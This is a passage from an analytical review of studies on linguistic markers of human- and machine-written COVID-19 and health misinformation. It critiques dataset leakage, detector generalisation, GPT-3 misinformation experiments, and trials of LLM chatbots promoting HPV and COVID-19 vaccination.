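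Fridman reasonably replies that health professionals are expected to favour numbers and assertive language, so if these features are more common in misinformation than in cancer centres' posts, the markers must reflect more than the difference between professionals and amateurs. But the features hardly separate misinformation from similar posts. Words of certainty appeared in 12% of the misinformation and 9% of the similar posts, numbers in 49% and 44%, and absolute words such as "never" in 21% and 22%. A program with 83% accuracy labelled most of these posts, so labelling errors may have made some real differences look smaller. Positive and negative emotion, the obvious markers to try after COVID-19 research, did not consistently help identify misinformation. Fridman suggests that people discussing cancer have similar feelings whether or not their claims are sound.

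Early COVID-19 research often used comparisons that made misinformation very easy to distinguish. *COVID-19 and Misinformation* (Antypas, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2021) compared tweets related to misinformation with randomly drawn tweets. The misinformation covered fewer topics, used a narrower vocabulary and was more negative, and a simple model that looked only at words identified it with over 80% accuracy. This was a useful first result, but it is little evidence that these markers indicate falsehood, because accurate tweets about hand-washing would also look narrow beside a random sample of Twitter.

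*A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Accurate COVID-19 Information versus Misinformation* began with 242 million tweets, of which 6.7 million remained after the researchers removed retweets and replies. A classifier matched these against 12,748 claims that fact-checkers had rejected, and it labeled 14,058 tweets as misinformation. The study compared the language of those tweets with that of 20,000 random tweets the classifier had not picked. Despite the size of the dataset, the labels are uncertain, because nobody had verified that the 20,000 tweets were accurate and the classifier's F1 score for misinformation was 0.70 on claims it had not seen in training.

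The differences were also small. Misinformation had more words for negative emotion (a correlation of 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect relationship), anger (0.13) and death (0.11). If the rates of negative words followed two bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.13 would mean that a single cutoff could classify about 55% of a balanced set correctly. The word "Gates" had the strongest correlation, at 0.20, followed closely by "Bill". A third of the misinformation concerned conspiracy theories, so the program's results mostly reflected the topics of the tweets.

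At the other extreme, *Can Pre-Transformer Models with Linguistic Insights Rival Basic Transformers?* (Wood, Parikh and Miller, 2025) used "fake" and "real" health stories from the same mainstream American news outlets. Medical experts had rated each story for faults such as exaggeration and missing information. Classifiers could not rely on differences in house style, and the best of the six reached an F1 of only 0.54 for the fake stories, compared with 0.44 for flagging every story. The task is also harder because a badly reported story is often misleading without being plainly false. Still, health misinformation on a platform is more likely to appear among other people's posts on the same subject than among press releases, so the low scores from matched comparisons are probably a better guide to how well detection would work in practice.

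### What "leakage-controlled" means

To and Chun call their analysis leakage-controlled. Leakage happens when information from the test texts reaches the model during training. On Twitter, this is usually caused by copying. If the same rumour is in both the training and the test data, the model can memorise the answer.

Oversampling can cause it as well. Matching the number of fake tweets means using each of the 5,415 non-fake tweets about four times. If researchers do this before setting aside the test tweets, nearly every non-fake tweet in the test will have an exact copy in the training data. The proper order is to remove duplicates, set aside the test tweets and only then repeat tweets in what remains.

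These precautions prevent a model from simply memorising repeated tweets, but not from learning where a tweet came from. That matters for the study's most impressive result, LightGBM's 0.97 on fake against non-fake tweets. The single features, the decision tree and AdaBoost all did much worse on this task than on the official one, yet LightGBM did slightly better. It may have found subtle combinations of features that go with falsehood. But the tweets came from four datasets, each collected and cleaned differently. If one dataset supplied many of the non-fake tweets and another many of the fake ones, a flexible model could score well by recognising the datasets. Training on three datasets and testing on the fourth would help distinguish these explanations, and To and Chun say that their markers need external validation before use.

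Another experiment shows that removing duplicates can change little. *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?* (Sikosana, 2026) returned to the CoVID19-FNIR dataset, which combines false claims collected from fact-checkers with true news from publishers. After exact duplicates were removed, a linear model that only adds up weights for short runs of words and letters still averaged a macro F1 (the mean of the two classes' F1 scores) of 0.997. Neural networks did no better. Sikosana points out that near-duplicates, paraphrases, shared templates and signatures of the source all survive this kind of cleaning, and treats the near-perfect score as a reason for suspicion.

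Sikosana and colleagues' 2026 system fits the same pattern. It was 99% accurate on CoVID19-FNIR and 98% accurate on Constraint, and in both datasets the true and false items come from different kinds of source. It was 80% accurate on the monkeypox tweets, which have no such difference in source. The team suggests that partial truths and emotive framing made these tweets harder to sort, but the lack of a source difference explains the lower accuracy at least as well.

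### Whether the markers agree

If the markers were features of misinformation in general, they should show the same pattern across studies, even when each study has its own flaws. Emotion comes closest to being this consistent. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a review in which health misinformation used more emotional arguments than factual information did in 14 of 15 studies.

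The evidence for readability as a marker is much weaker. The 2025 study found false posts far harder to read, but Carlos Carrasco-Farré's *The fingerprints of misinformation* (2022), one of the papers that Hendrix (2022) covered in *Researchers Query Misinformation and Interventions to Address It*, found misinformation 3% easier to read in a study of more than 92,000 news articles. If that refers to the reading grade, a twelfth-grade article would drop by about a third of a school year. Carrasco-Farré also found that misinformation had less varied vocabulary, more negative sentiment and more appeals to morality. Readability formulas are more stable on articles than on tweets because articles are longer, so the readability result deserves some weight, but it can hardly support a detector.

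Wan, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven analytics of COVID-19 ‘infodemic’*, compared 5,000 false and 5,000 true headlines and claims about the virus and got a third result. The false ones had longer sentences (14.6 words against 9.8) but shorter words (5.4 letters against 5.9). In the monkeypox study of 1.4 million tweets, by contrast, misinformation had shorter sentences and longer words.

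Their result for lexical variety needs a correction for length. Different words made up 14.25% of the false text and 20.46% of the true text, but the false text was about 53% longer, which lowers its share. As a rule of thumb, vocabulary grows roughly with the square root of length, so the true headlines would have had about 12,100 different words at the length of the false ones, which had 10,252. A difference remains, but it is much smaller than the one between the percentages.

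| Marker | What the studies found in misinformation | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Much harder (Sikosana and colleagues, 2025); slightly easier (Carrasco-Farré); longer sentences but shorter words (Wan and colleagues) | No |
| Negativity | More negative (Antypas and colleagues; the 242-million-tweet study; Carrasco-Farré; Wan and colleagues); no consistent effect for cancer (Fridman) | Mostly |
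| Fear | More fear words (Sikosana and colleagues, 2025); more words about death, which is only a rough substitute (the 242-million-tweet study) | Too little evidence |
| Lexical variety | Narrower (Antypas and colleagues; Carrasco-Farré; Wan and colleagues) | Yes |
| Punctuation | Fewer exclamation marks (Sikosana and colleagues, 2025); more quotation marks, semicolons and dashes (the 242-million-tweet study) | Not comparable |

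Negativity and a narrow vocabulary are the best candidates for real markers of misinformation, but neither is specific to it. Accurate tweets about a pandemic can also be negative, because there is plenty of bad news to report, and people who tweet often about one subject will repeat their words whether they are right or wrong.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Testing a veracity detector on somebody else's data is a direct way to find out whether it has learned anything general. In *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, Bang, Ishii and colleagues (2021) trained the neural network RoBERTa-large on the Constraint dataset. They measured its weighted F1, an average of the scores for real and fake posts that counts the larger class more. It was 0.98 on Constraint's own test posts and 0.34 on a different set of COVID-19 tweets.

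The detector caught 99% of the fake tweets, but it also labelled about 80% of the real ones as fake. A program that called every tweet real would have scored about 0.80, since only 28 of the 200 test tweets were fake. RoBERTa-large, without any training on the task, scored 0.46, which was also better than the detector.

The most frequent words in the two datasets suggest a reason for these mistakes. Constraint's real posts, many of them from health authorities, often contain "cases", "tests", "deaths" and "total". The real tweets in the other dataset more often contain "people", "virus" and "health". Any detector that identifies reliable posts by their similarity to official ones would be likely to make the same mistakes.

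Bang and colleagues raised the score outside Constraint to 0.54 by training on just 64 of the 6,420 Constraint posts, but the score on Constraint fell to 0.88. However, they chose the 64 partly by how much each post helped with a sample from the second dataset, so that dataset was no longer a completely independent test.

Their outside test was small, but larger experiments had similar results. In *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, Suprem and Pu (2022) trained detectors on each of nine datasets and tested them on all nine. Two of these, CoAID and COVID Rumor, are also among To and Chun's sources. The detector trained on CoAID had an F1 of 0.97 on CoAID and between 0.47 and 0.79 on the other datasets, including 0.55 on COVID Rumor. The detector trained on COVID Rumor had an F1 of 0.83 on its own dataset and 0.40 on CoAID. Pooling such datasets may therefore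 hide the disagreement between them without resolving it.

Suprem and Pu found that detectors did better on outside texts that resembled their training data. They therefore let a detector decline to answer when a text looked unfamiliar, which typically raised F1 by 0.1 to 0.2. This is sensible if a person can check the texts it skips, but it helps less at the start of an outbreak, when most rumours are new.

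These were fairly small models by today's standards, and size does seem to help. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a method that looks for a "falsehood direction" in the internal activity of newer language models such as Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy dropped by up to 20% when this direction was applied to a different general dataset of claims, and by 5% to 10% between two better-matched datasets, with smaller losses in larger models. The choice of training data still mattered a good deal. *Yesterday's News* (2024), a benchmark of how misinformation detectors perform on new kinds of data, likewise attributes the losses to the datasets, which miss much of the variety online because reliable labels are expensive.

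At least one detector has transferred well between datasets. *E-CaTCH* (2025) presents a detector that reached 88% accuracy on a COVID-19 dataset after training only on Fakeddit, a collection from a different platform, and 89% when the two datasets were swapped. But the detector also examines images and groups posts by event and time, so its accuracy doesn't show that the wording alone would have been enough.

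## COVID-19 misinformation written by GPT-3

People wrote all the pandemic posts compared so far. *Synthetic Lies* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early direct test of whether the same markers appear in misinformation written by a language model. It used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so the results are weak evidence of what current models write. The study is still worth close attention because it paired human-written and machine-written items on the same story, and because later researchers have reused its texts.

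### One story, two writers

The researchers pooled 12,408 false items about COVID-19 from three collections, CoVID19-FNIR, Constraint and COVID Rumor. A program grouped them into five topics by the words they shared, and the team took the 50 most typical items from each topic. They outlined the basic story, purpose and any evidence in each of these 250 items. GPT-3 turned every outline into a news item and an ordinary post, which made 500 texts.

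Using outlines was sensible. If the prompts had included the original wording, GPT-3 might have copied its style, and any shared markers would have meant little.

To compare the language, the team used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that calculates the share of a text's words in each category, such as anxiety or risk. The published averages imply that the team matched texts of the same type, giving 97 pairs of news items and 153 pairs of posts. The last column below divides each difference by the typical spread within the two groups.

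| Share of words | Human | GPT-3 | Relative change | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 0.75% | 0.08% | −89% | −0.6 |
| All emotion | 3.06% | 4.27% | +39% | 0.4 |
| Positive emotion | 1.36% | 2.04% | +50% | 0.3 |
| Negative emotion | 1.67% | 2.17% | +30% | 0.2 |
| Anxiety | 0.34% | 0.55% | +59% | 0.2 |
| Risk | 0.82% | 1.36% | +67% | 0.3 |
| Reasoning (cause, insight and so on) | 5.80% | 8.57% | +48% | 0.6 |
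| Tentative words | 1.19% | 1.80% | +52% | 0.3 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but the relative changes make them look bigger than they are. In a text of about 89 words, the average length for GPT-3, the increase in negative emotion is less than half a word. If the rates followed bell curves, a single cutoff on negative emotion would identify the writer correctly about 55% of the time, and one on reasoning words about 61%. Anger, sadness and certainty did not differ significantly.

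How GPT-3's style differed from human writing also depended on the genre. Its posts contained about twice as many anxiety words as the human posts (0.52% vs. 0.25%), but its news items contained only slightly more than the human news items (0.59% vs. 0.49%). A detector that relies on anxiety words to identify GPT-3's posts could therefore miss the same false story when GPT-3 writes it as a news item.

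Three of the researchers also read the GPT-3 texts to look for patterns. They found added detail in 339 of the 500 (68%), such as experts' names, statistics and vivid accounts of events. For example, GPT-3 added a quotation from a named specialist at a named university to a claim that doctors recommended steam against the virus. A conclusion or call for action appeared in 148 texts (30%), a personal tone in 141 (28%) and some expression of uncertainty in 66 (13%). The team did not publish matching counts for the human items, so these figures show how common the patterns were in GPT-3's writing but not whether they were more common than in human writing. The researchers noted that the human items could sound just as personal.

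### Problems with both halves of the pairs

Some of the "human misinformation" was probably written by fact-checkers, as in the 2025 study by Sikosana and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues replaced items that were corrections, but they kept some neutral descriptions of false claims. One of their examples of a human post describes a photo shared "alongside a claim that it shows two Italian doctors" who had died, which is not how someone trying to spread the rumour would put it. GPT-3 turned the story into a message of condolence, beginning "It is with great sadness". The researchers present this pair as a case of the model adding emotion, but they are comparing its text with a fact-checker's summary, so the example shows little about how emotional the original rumour was.

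Length may explain much of the added detail. Constraint's posts average perhaps 30 words, about a third of the length of GPT-3's texts. Longer texts have more room for experts and reasons, which GPT-3 had to invent because the outlines contained so little. The difference in informal language is more reliable. Fact-checkers use little slang, so their summaries would make the human half look more formal than real posts, and the true gap is probably wider than the measured one.

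Some of the machine-written half isn't misinformation. In one example, the outline included the claims that sunshine and hot drinks protect against the virus and that masks don't work, but GPT-3's post warned that misinformation was circulating and recommended washing hands and wearing a mask. The researchers mention rare cases where GPT-3's text disputed a claim, but they still counted all 500 texts as misinformation. This matters for the finding about uncertainty, because text that hedges may not be endorsing the falsehood.

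### A detector that missed 27 texts out of 500

Zhou and colleagues next tested COVID-Twitter-BERT, a neural network trained on tweets about the pandemic, as a misinformation detector. They used the version that had won the Constraint contest with a weighted F1 of 0.987, and ran it on the 500 GPT-3 texts and 500 human-written false items not used in its training.

| | Caught | Missed | Recall | F1 |
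|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human items | 498 | 2 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| GPT-3 items | 473 | 27 | 0.946 | 0.972 |

The detector missed GPT-3's texts more than 13 times as often as human-written ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance, yet it still caught almost 95% of them. This is weak evidence that the markers of human misinformation carry over to machine-written text, because the test contained no true texts. A program that labelled everything false would have had perfect recall and a perfect F1. Over-flagging is a real risk, since the detector that Bang and colleagues trained on Constraint wrongly flagged most of the true tweets in another dataset.

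Many of the 27 texts that the detector missed sounded like official announcements, with phrases such as "taking steps to prevent" and few strong words like "kill" or "die". Twenty-one of the 27 mentioned an authority such as a government or the WHO. Constraint's real posts come largely from health authorities, so a detector trained on them may have learned to treat an official tone as a sign of truth. A person could exploit this by asking a model to copy a trusted outlet's style. The evidence that the detector relied on tone is only suggestive, because GPT-3 used the word "government" a lot in general, and the researchers don't report how often authorities appeared in the 473 texts that the detector caught. Thirteen of the missed texts also contained some accurate information, so the detector may not have been entirely wrong about them.

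### Checklists for readers

Guides to spotting misinformation often recommend looking for sources and evidence. Zhou and colleagues took three questions from a guide by the journalists Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel: who the sources are, what the evidence is, and what other explanations are possible. They expanded these with published credibility criteria and WHO advice, then checked 120 pairs of human and GPT-3 texts against the resulting list.

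| What the text does | Human | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 35.8% | 43.3% |
| Gives reasons to trust the source | 14.2% | 28.3% |
| Uses statistics | 5.0% | 14.2% |
| Uses testimony from experts or authorities | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| Cites documents, photos or recordings | 27.5% | 24.2% |
| Acknowledges alternatives or uncertainty | 0.8% | 19.2% |
| Presents different standpoints | 1.7% | 11.7% |
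| Uses assertive language such as "must" | 10.8% | 31.7% |

All the differences are significant except those for citing a source and for documents. Among news items, however, GPT-3's cited sources significantly more often than the human ones, at 57% against 40%. The researchers conclude that such checklists may no longer be enough, because machine-written misinformation can satisfy them.

That seems right for a reader who treats the guide as a checklist, but the guide also asks why anyone should believe the sources, and GPT-3's evidence would often fail that test. One of its texts claims that a University of Southampton study showed that hot drinks and sunlight help to neutralise the virus, but a reader who searched for the study would be unlikely to find it. Most of the GPT-3 texts also failed most of the criteria. More than half cited no source, and about four in five acknowledged no alternative.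 The researchers did not ask any readers to use the guidelines, so their result describes the features of the texts, not how many people the texts would fool.

### Falsehood or the request?

Zhou and colleagues compared false items written by people with supposedly false items written by GPT-3. Any differences they found could reflect machine authorship, but this comparison cannot show which markers separate a model's false statements from its true ones. Finding those markers requires true and false text from the same model.

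*Beyond Belief* makes a closer comparison, between misinformation and neutral text written by the same two models from 2024. It found vague quantities, unnamed groups and loose dates only in the misinformation. The misinformation also tended to have shorter words, by 0.18 to 1.08 letters on average, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten combinations of model and topic.

It is unclear whether these markers come from falsehood. In a separate part of the project, the researchers collected 10,794 texts that four other models had written in response to requests for misinformation. GPT-4o mini, one of the four, judged how credible and shareable each text seemed, and 8,201 passed. Two people checked 150 of these for accuracy and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, eight as misleading and none as verifiably false. All eight misleading texts stemmed from a made-up statistic that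 the researchers had supplied. The checkers often disagreed about whether a text was true or unverifiable, but they agreed completely on which ones were problematic.

This audit did not cover the texts with the vague phrases, so it doesn't establish where the phrases came from, but it does show that a model can respond to a request for misinformation without stating anything false. "Many residents are worried" is nearly impossible to disprove and is probably true of something in most towns. The phrases may therefore reflect the slant that the researchers asked for. If so, a program that looked for them would detect persuasion more than falsehood.

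Other features of the texts also depended on the request. None of the 10,794 texts gave the reader a concrete instruction, and 96% of the health texts that passed the filter never used "you". They read like institutional reports. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for notices that addressed the reader and asked for action, they got 980. A detector that relied on commands and direct address would miss nearly all the reports, many of which came from the same two models.

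*From Generation to Detection* found a much harsher style in fake headlines. It compared five sets of about 22,000 machine-written fake headlines with a set of real ones. The fake headlines were more toxic, negative and subjective, and used more language about authority. The negativity is consistent with human misinformation, but journalists presumably wrote the real headlines, so the differences could come from either falsehood or machine authorship. The prompt could also have affected the style, since a model instructed to write fake news may produce a caricature of it.

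The headline study then asked two models to identify the fake headlines. Without hints or examples, GPT-4o mini averaged an F1 of 0.68 and GPT-5 mini averaged 0.58. Either hints about the linguistic markers or a few examples raised the averages to about 0.70. If these scores are for the fake headlines in a balanced test, labeling every headline fake would have scored 0.67. The hints noticeably helped GPT-5 mini, but neither model became a very useful detector.

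### Longer health articles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also called *From Generation to Detection*, tested detection on true and false health news written by both people and machines. They gathered about 5,800 human-written articles, roughly four-fifths of them reliable, and used five small open models to write about 28,900 new articles on the same topics. They then asked general-purpose models to judge whether each article was reliable, and reported the scores for reliable and unreliable articles separately.

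They used macro F1, which is awkward when a test contains only one kind of article. If a model classifies a share r of the articles correctly, the F1 is 2r ÷ (1 + r) for the kind that is present and 0 for the kind that is absent, so the average is r ÷ (1 + r). This can't exceed 0.5 unless every answer is right, in which case the software usually reports 1. The published scores follow exactly this pattern, so it is possible to work backwards to r:

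| Model judging the text alone | Unreliable human articles caught | Unreliable machine articles caught | Reliable human articles wrongly flagged | Reliable machine articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 50% | 22% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, no examples | 33% | 2% | under 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, five examples | 60% | 31% | under 1% | 23% |
| Qwen2-VL, five examples | 53% | 13% | under 1% | under 1% |

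GPT-4o's recall fell by more than half on machine-written articles, a far larger drop than Zhou and colleagues found. This time the false-positive rate is also available. After seeing five examples, Llama wrongly flagged about 23% of the reliable machine-written articles but almost none of the reliable human-written ones (last column). It seems to have treated signs of machine authorship as signs of unreliability, which would be a serious fault in a program that screened AI-drafted health advice.

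The labels on the machine-written articles may also be unreliable, because they came from the human articles whose topics they covered. Five people reviewed the collection for quality, but this doesn't mean they checked every claim. A model that writes from a short summary of a misleading article may leave out or correct the error, so some of GPT-4o's apparent misses could be accurate articles with the wrong label.

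### What people actually post

Laboratory texts, which models write on request, don't show what people choose to publish. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 misleading posts on X, formerly Twitter, from January 2023 to January 2025. Users had attached explanations to these posts through Community Notes, the platform's fact-checking system. The researchers used a language model to analyze the notes and identified 6,024 posts (7.3%) that contained AI-generated material.

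| Tone | AI-generated | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 12.4% | 10.1% |
| Neutral | 27.1% | 17.7% |
| Negative | 60.6% | 72.3% |

The authors emphasise that the AI-generated posts were more often positive, but the increase in neutral posts was four times as large. Most of the posts were still negative, but the shift away from negative posts is the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues and the headline study found for negative language.

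Pictures and videos are the most likely reason. Only 12.6% of the AI-generated posts had no media attached, compared with 30.2% of the others, and some of those included a link to media elsewhere. The language model that labelled the tone processed images and video frames as well as text. It could therefore label a post with a cheerful fake picture of a celebrity as positive whatever the caption said, and a person may have written the caption. Entertainment accounted for 18.7% of the AI-generated posts and 9.9% of the rest.

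Health made up just 3.8% of the AI-generated posts, or about 230 of them. If these included media as often as the other AI-generated posts, only about 30 were text alone, too few to support any conclusion about the style of machine-written health misinformation. The small number is also no evidence that such text is rare on X. People can often see that a picture is fake, but they are much less likely to notice that a model wrote a plausible paragraph, so Drolsbach and colleagues probably counted many machine-written texts among the posts they did not class as AI-generated.

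Some machine-written text does spread widely. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* reports on three false stories that China's internet regulator had singled out as made with AI. One gave a death rate of 5.2% in 2024 for people born after 1980. The others described a ban on food delivery in Guangzhou and a fine of 1.4 million yuan for a fruit seller in Shandong. These are only anecdotes picked by a regulator, but each names a place, a group or an exact figure. A search for "many residents" or "in recent months" could easily have missed them.

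*Beyond Belief* points to a similar gap between laboratory and real misinformation. The study looked for ten common forms of false claim in 4,298 fact-checked claims from 2023 and 5,090 from 2024. The most common was a picture or video said to show some event, which made up 12% of the claims in 2023 and 15% in 2024. The three forms that resemble an official announcement each made up about half a percent or less, yet the models mostly wrote in this style. Fact-checkers' archives don't represent everything that circulates, but a detector developed on such laboratory texts would be trained on a kind of claim that fact-checkers rarely see.

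### Retraining the detector

Zhou and colleagues suggest adding machine-written misinformation to detectors' training data. Malek, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach in *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models for Automated Detection*. They trained BERT, a small language model, on Constraint and CoVID19-FNIR together, hoping that the mix of casual and formal writing would prepare it for machine-written text. All the misinformation they added was written by people.

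Their detector missed 15 of the 500 GPT-3 texts, compared with 27 for the earlier one. (The paper calls these misses "false positives", but they are misinformation that the detector failed to flag.) That is 44% fewer misses, although recall rose only from 94.6% to 97.0%. With numbers this small, the improvement could be partly luck. A simple test that treats the two results as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.06.

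The test also has a leakage problem. GPT-3 had retold stories from CoVID19-FNIR, Constraint and COVID Rumor, and Malek and colleagues trained their detector on two-thirds of the combined data from the first two. Their detector had therefore probably seen the human versions of many of the test stories, while the earlier detector had this advantage only for stories from Constraint. The two detectors were also different models, so the new data may not account for all of the improvement. And because the 500 texts include no reliable ones, the better recall could simply mean that the new detector flags more texts of any kind, reliable or not.

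The result gives some reason to train on varied writing, but it doesn't show what training on machine-written health misinformation would achieve. A proper test would need reliable and unreliable texts from the same models, a check of each text's accuracy, and stories that do not appear in the training data. Without reliable machine-written texts, the detector could learn to flag machine authorship, as Llama seems to have done.

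### Which markers carry over

Only some markers of human pandemic misinformation also appear in misinformation written by models, and at least one reverses. The machine-written texts also have markers not found in the human ones.

| Marker | In machine-written misinformation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | More than in human misinformation (Zhou and colleagues) and in real headlines; less in AI-generated posts on X, which are mostly visual | Carries over in text written on request |
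| Fear | More words for anxiety and risk, mainly in posts (Zhou and colleagues) | Carries over, but weakly |
| Word length | Shorter than in neutral text by the same models (*Beyond Belief*) | Unclear, since studies of human text disagree |
| Informal language | Almost absent from GPT-3's texts | Reverses |
| Named experts, statistics and admitted uncertainty | More common in GPT-3's texts than in the human items | New, though partly an effect of length |
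| Vague quantities, groups and dates | Only in text requested as misinformation (*Beyond Belief*) | New, but may reflect the request |

None of these studies reliably shows whether GPT-3's misinformation has low lexical variety, the most consistent marker of misinformation written by people. Machine writing often has a narrow vocabulary whether or not it is misinformation.

The loss of informal language is probably the most damaging change for a detector trained on human posts. Such a detector may have learned that casual writing suggests falsehood and official writing suggests truth, and models can easily write official prose. Negative emotion and fear are more promising markers, but the differences are small and depend on the genre. Writers of accurate health messages also have good reason to mention danger.

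## Vaccine messages and health explanations written by language models

Most of the machine-written texts discussed so far came from requests for misinformation. Many people want a model to persuade honestly, though, and marker-based detection assumes that the accurate text it writes for them will also have the markers of pandemic misinformation. Experiments with vaccine messages and chatbots can test this assumption because most of the text in them is true. Some also measured whether people changed their minds, which helps to show what persuades them.

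### GPT-3 against the CDC

*Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison, now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-3 to write messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, before the disease existed, and the model made many mistakes. Only 22 of its 92 messages (24%) were accurate, relevant and persuasive enough to use without editing.

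The team chose ten good GPT-3 messages and compared them with ten messages from the CDC. In an online study, 852 people each rated one message without being told who wrote it. On a five-point scale of argument strength, unvaccinated readers gave GPT-3's messages 3.05 and the CDC's 2.76. Vaccinated readers gave them 4.17 and 4.07. Unvaccinated readers also had a slightly positive attitude to vaccination after reading a GPT-3 message and a slightly negative one after reading a CDC message.

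A second study, with 1,496 people, found the same advantage for GPT-3 when the messages had no label. Labelling GPT-3's messages as AI-written lowered their argument strength score from 3.93 to 3.60, the same as that of the unlabelled CDC messages.

The comparison favoured GPT-3 because the researchers chose its best output but did not look for the CDC's best. This is a fair test of a model with a careful editor, which is probably how a health department would use one, but a poor test of the model alone. The researchers also did not measure whether readers got vaccinated.

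### Conversations with hesitant parents

In newer trials, participants can argue back. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, tested a chatbot on 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. *JAMA Network Open* published the trial in 2026 as *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*. Each parent had a child aged 11 to 17 who, as far as the parent knew, had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and some other cancers. The parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year at an average of 27 on a scale from 0 to 100.

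About a week later, the researchers randomly divided the parents into four groups. One group saw no message, and another read official leaflets from their own country's health authorities for at least three minutes. The other two groups talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The researchers instructed the model to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for hesitating. One version of the chatbot wrote in its usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and the other used a conversational tone and at most three sentences per message.

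The table gives each group's likelihood of vaccinating compared with the group that saw no message, after adjusting for the parents' earlier answers. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant.

| Points above the no-message group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official leaflets | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3* | 3.7* |
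| Chatbot, conversational | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0* |

The chatbots clearly worked at first, but no better than a leaflet, and the conversational chatbot did significantly worse. After 45 days, most of the chatbots' effect was gone. The evidence that the leaflets' effect was more durable is weak, although Sehgal and colleagues conclude that it lasted and the chatbots' did not. At 45 days, the leaflets were only 2.2 points ahead of the usual-style chatbot, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

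None of the three significantly increased the number of children vaccinated within 45 days, but the estimates are too rough to rule out a useful effect. For the usual-style chatbot, they range from slightly lower odds of vaccination to more than triple the odds. More parents also dropped out of the chatbot groups. About 19% of each chatbot group gave no answer immediately after the session, compared with 10% of the no-message group and 13% of the leaflet group. The researchers filled these gaps with statistical estimates, but if the chatbots annoyed the parents who left, the true effect would be smaller than the table suggests.

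Chatbots did better in two other trials, probably because of what they were compared with. In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, Sehgal and colleagues report an American trial in which conversations with GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intention to vaccinate against HPV more than a CDC brochure did. However, parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and they answered the questions in the same session.

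*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou et al., 2025) reports a school-based trial in China that gave parents of girls access to a chatbot for two weeks. By the end, 7.1% had got their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who received the usual care. This is the best evidence that a chatbot can change what people do. It is weaker evidence about the effect of wording, because 49.1% of the chatbot group also consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the usual-care group. The chatbot may have worked largely by leading parents to consult a professional.

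These conversations are useful examples for designing a detector because they are meant to persuade and seem accurate. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, a clinician checked 50 chatbot responses that contained a lot of evidence-based information and found no errors.

### Readers judging true and false tweets

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) compared true and false tweets written by GPT-3 and by humans. They collected 220 tweets, split equally among the four combinations. Most of the 11 topics concerned health, such as vaccines and autism, but others included climate change and the flat Earth. Unlike the *Synthetic Lies* researchers, the team kept only those GPT-3 tweets that were true or false as requested. In all, 697 people judged a sample of the tweets.

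| Share judged accurate | Written by people | Written by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate tweets | 72% | 84% |
| False tweets | 8% | 11% |

GPT-3's tweets were more believable whether they were true or false, but the gain was four times as large for accurate tweets, a difference the paper's title doesn't reflect. Readers still rejected 89% of GPT-3's false tweets. Many presumably already knew that the Earth is round and that vaccines don't cause autism, so this result shows little about whether the wording helped them spot the falsehoods. A new rumour about an unfamiliar disease would be a harder test.

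Readers could not tell whether a person or GPT-3 had written the tweets. They attributed 63% of the human tweets and 63% of GPT-3's tweets to a person. Trust in text they recognised as machine-written therefore does not explain why they found GPT-3's tweets more believable.

### Explaining why a claim is false

Corrections of misinformation are also persuasive texts, and both models and professionals can write them. Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on *Synthetic Lies*, compared the two in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts*. They collected 1,498 articles in which fact-checkers explained why a claim about COVID-19 was wrong, had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B write articles about the same claims, and measured the style of both sets with automatic tools.

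| Feature | Models' articles compared with fact-checkers' |
|---|---|
| Use of evidence and credibility to persuade | Less |
| "Impact", or stressing how much something matters | Less |
| Certainty | Less, by a small margin |
| Appeals to authority and fairness | Less |
| References to values such as tradition and conformity | Less |
| Words for reasoning | More |
| Reading grade | Higher, so harder to read |

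Ninety-nine people each compared five pairs of articles, again without knowing that a model had written any of them. They found the model's article more persuasive in 62% of cases and the fact-checker's in 29%, although by the measures above the models should have been less persuasive. The results were almost the same for clarity and for including the necessary information.

The contradiction may arise partly because the measurements and the readers' choices concern different articles. The fact-checkers' articles averaged 765 words and the models' 335. To make the pairs look alike, the researchers chose human articles of 250 to 350 words to show readers, and these may not be typical of fact-checkers' work. The program that measured persuasive techniques may also be unreliable here, because its makers built it for good-faith requests rather than fact-checks.

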